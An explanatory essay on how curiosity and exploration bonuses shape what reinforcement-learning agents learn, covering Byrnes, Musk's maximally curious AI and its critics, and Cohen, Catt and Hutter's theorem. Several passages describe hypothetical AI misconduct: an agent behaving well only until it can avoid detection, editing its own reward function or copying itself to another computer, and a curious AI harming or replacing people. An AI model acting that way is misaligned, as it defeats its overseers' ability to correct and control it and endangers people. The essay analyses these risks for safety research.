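An exploration bonus is a few lines of training code that a designer can easily delete. The trained agent may still seek out new things afterwards, because it doesn't need that code to act.

Suppose a delivery robot learns its job in an office building. It receives an extrinsic reward for each parcel it delivers and a bonus for entering rooms it has seldom visited. The reward function is the code that calculates both amounts after every action. The robot learns its value function from those amounts and can use it to judge whether a door is worth opening. What the robot pursues is distinct from both functions, and shows only in its choices across many situations, including some that never came up in training. Two robots could behave identically in the training building and then differ in a new one, where one heads for unfamiliar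 rooms and the other only for rooms where a recipient might be.

Using separate functions for evaluation and guidance resolves the preferences-parameters confound. But each function is still only code, and what an agent learns from it can differ from what the designer had in mind.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward systems, gives the example of the many people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would reward taking the drug, but their learned value function rates it as bad, and they act on the value function. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function. For instance, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

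An agent that plans ahead is in the same position, since it judges a plan with its value function and gets the reward only after carrying the plan out. A disappointing result usually corrects the estimate for next time. Byrnes points out that the correction comes too late for some plans, such as editing the reward function or copying the agent to another computer.

### After the bonus is gone

The robot keeps its habits until further training changes them, as did the agent that had learned the detour through the side room. Say the robot's value estimate is 1 for a side trip to a storeroom, all of it from the bonus, and 0.5 for going straight to the delivery desk. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded visit lowers the storeroom's estimate by 10%, so the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven visits. In a building with 200 storerooms and a separate estimate for each, the robot would waste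 1,400 trips. A neural network might need far fewer, because an unrewarded visit to one storeroom would also lower its estimates for the others.

Removing the bonus can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose the robot tried the lift once, when it was out of order, and has valued it at zero ever since. A bonus for rarely used routes might have sent the robot back to the lift. Without one, a robot that always takes the option with the highest estimate will never try the lift again, so its estimate will stay at zero even though the lift now works.

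A taste for novelty can also survive because it is useful. If recipients are often in rooms the robot hasn't visited, the extrinsic reward will keep reinforcing the habit of opening unfamiliar doors. This makes it hard to tell whether the robot seeks novelty as a means or for its own sake. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* draws this distinction for people. They mostly want truth because it helps them make useful predictions, but a child who loves dinosaurs has other reasons for learning about them. One test for the robot is to give it the recipient's room number. If it valued unfamiliar rooms only as a means, it would go straight there.

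Few experiments have tested which effects of an exploration bonus last after it is gone, and the closest ones had different results. In Taxi, old bonuses still misled the summed-reward agents after exploration stopped, while in Montezuma's Revenge, the PIES agents lost useful behaviour as their bonus faded. These were small agents in games, and none had to choose between doing a task and exploring in an unfamiliar environment where the bonus was gone and exploring had a downside.

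### Why curiosity is an unusual reward

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and their results. Nearly every reward in research on reinforcement learning and language models is behaviourist. Curiosity is one of the rare textbook exceptions, because the reward also depends on what the agent predicted. If two agents take the same action and see the same screen, but only one of them failed to predict it, only that agent gets a bonus.

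The distinction matters to Byrnes because of an argument about deception. A penalty for stealing takes effect only when someone detects the theft, so "don't steal" and "don't get caught" earn the same reward. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn the second rule and behave well only until it can safely misbehave. Human social instincts seem to work differently, because they respond to thoughts as well as deeds. People can feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, even if nobody is watching. Byrnes hopes that rewards which depend on an AI's internal state could produce something similar.

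Programmers can write rewards of this general type, and the curiosity reward is an example. But a curiosity reward depends on how well the agent predicts, which is unrelated to whether the agent intends harm. Byrnes's argument mainly concerns future agents that learn much as brains do, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have found a reward that would make them safe.

Byrnes also treats designing a reward and designing a motive as different tasks. A reward has to be written in code, whereas people usually describe a motive in ordinary language, such as "keep humans in control". Turning that description into code is difficult because when an AI learns its own model of the world, no part of the model is labelled "human" or "off switch".

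One reader suggested that a well-defined goal could serve as the reward. Byrnes replied that the agent might still learn some other goal from that reward, and that if a designer had captured the right motive in code, it would be better to put that code directly into the agent's planner and skip reinforcement learning.

Automated reward search doesn't remove the problem either. Byrnes accepts that designers may need trial and error to set the strength of each drive. But if every reward function in the search leads to a dangerous agent, a better search will still produce one. The tests can also mislead, because an AI that showed compassion towards other AIs in a simulation might be indifferent to humans.

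### Useful for learning, bad for motives

In a forum discussion, Byrnes argued that curiosity is probably essential for training a capable agent in a complex environment. Researchers already use it for Montezuma's Revenge, and animals much simpler than humans seem to have it. Byrnes expects programmers to include it in the reward function of a future general AI because it works.

But Byrnes thinks curiosity makes it harder to align an AI, that is, to give it the motives its designers intend. An AI might care about a man trapped in a burning house and also be curious about how people behave when they are on fire. Any weight it gives to that curiosity counts against saving him.

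Byrnes's proposed solution is to switch off the curiosity reward once the AI is intelligent enough to seek information for a purpose, as people do when they read a very boring book because they need what is in it. Another participant objected that an AI without curiosity might not look around enough to notice a fire hose. Byrnes replied that an intelligent AI could learn from experience that looking around helps, just as a chess program can learn that losing its queen usually loses the game, and so needs no built-in drive to protect the queen.

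The analogy is reasonable for an AI that already understands why information is useful, but it doesn't show when an AI in training reaches that point. The proposal also assumes that switching off the reward would remove the motive. As with the delivery robot, further training might remove it, but deleting the reward code alone would not.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

In 2023, after founding the AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed making an AI "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He expected such an AI to want to understand the universe and to favour humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because that raises the question of whose morality to use, and because he worried that the AI could flip to the opposite of its moral code.

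The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and answered the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the aim, but argued that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous and that nobody knew how to build one.

Scientists who are curious about fruit flies usually end up harming them. An AI that found people interesting might likewise make half of them suffer, to compare them with the half it let flourish. It might also lose interest. Alexander notes that researchers have occasionally built colonies of happy rats, but went back to other experiments once they had learned the result. If an AI could scan people and run simulations, keeping society intact may not be an efficient way to study it.

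The formulas for exploration bonuses support part of this objection. Information gain runs out. If an AI has a million bits of uncertainty about how people behave, it can expect to gain at most a million bits, however long it studies them. A prediction-error bonus would last as long as people stayed unpredictable, but the AI could get the same bonus from a television showing static. Neither formula distinguishes a happy person from a miserable one who is equally hard to predict.

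Alexander also objects that training can't single out the right kind of curiosity. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and it goes on to discover lost cities and send probes to distant moons. It might have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. A powerful AI with that goal could do best by destroying the solar system, since it would then know everything about what was left. If the AI had learned to value complexity instead, it might prefer random noise to people.

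Alexander also argues that people should keep the ability to change what an AI does. The owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious, and can tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. The owner would not have that option if curiosity were the AI's own goal. Alexander thinks understanding the universe could be an admirable goal for an AI, but not the whole plan for making it safe.

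### The argument in 2026

Musk defended the idea in *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while serving terrible governments. Musk replied that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. Asked why a truth-seeking AI would care about human consciousness, Musk said this was a probability, not a certainty, and trying was better than not trying.

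Patel then asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than anything else it could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that replacing humanity would produce only a few more robots, all alike, and lose all the information humanity provides. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about variety could build different kinds of robots. Mowshowitz adds that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are separate goals, and that an AI that only had to understand where humanity is going would find this easiest if humanity had no future.

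Musk's comparison of people with rocks shows only that a curious AI would have some reason to keep people. To conclude that it would keep them, we would have to compare keeping them with everything else the AI could do. Musk's point about identical robots covers only one alternative.

The supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects, much as Alexander does, that training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth, and that happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths. As evidence for the first objection, it cites xAI's model Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The incident shows how far a model's behaviour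 can depart from what a company wants, but it came after a written instruction, so it is weak evidence about what a curiosity reward would do.

In October 2026 Musk again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for alignment, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. Musk compared humanity's likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly leave alone. In a December interview, also translated by Huxiu, Musk suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal refers to people directly, so it doesn't depend on their staying interesting. A designer would still have to turn it into a reward and check what the AI learned from it.

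### The danger to the agent itself

Exploration can also be dangerous for the agent. Most theory assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without that assumption.

Their theorem is about agents with a very strong guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between such an agent's expected return and the best possible return from its present position must shrink to zero with probability 1. An agent that has fallen into a hole it can't escape still meets this standard if it does as well as possible from there.

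The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to collect nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Suppose the agent keeps passing a red button and has pressed it 50 times without result. It can't rule out from experience that the 51st press would bring the maximum reward forever. If that were true and it never pressed the button again, it would permanently fall short of the best return, which would break the guarantee. So it must press again, and the same reasoning applies after 51 presses. The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already received nearly the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button.

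The argument applies to any finite plan that a computer could carry out. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will try every such plan from it infinitely often. Some of these plans may destroy the agent. If one has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

So with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Incapacitation would greatly reduce what an advanced agent could do in the real world, just as a person kept away from everything dangerous couldn't do much. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time.

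The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's destruction, so it also applies to an accident that harms other people. It gives no date for the event, and it applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. None of the game-playing agents with curiosity bonuses has that guarantee. The theorem does apply to Inq, a theoretical agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. According to that paper, Inq's inquisitiveness distracts it from maximising reward.

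An agent that explores only when it expects to benefit can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable model of its environment and chooses the actions with the best expected return. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will never come is about 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though it may miss a better reward forever.

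Cohen and colleagues propose a different compromise, an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof requires that Mentee discount the distant future heavily enough and that the mentor's actual policy be among those Mentee considers possible. In a simple environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than both the asymptotically optimal agents and its own weak mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must be someone who wouldn't cause a disaster while exploring.
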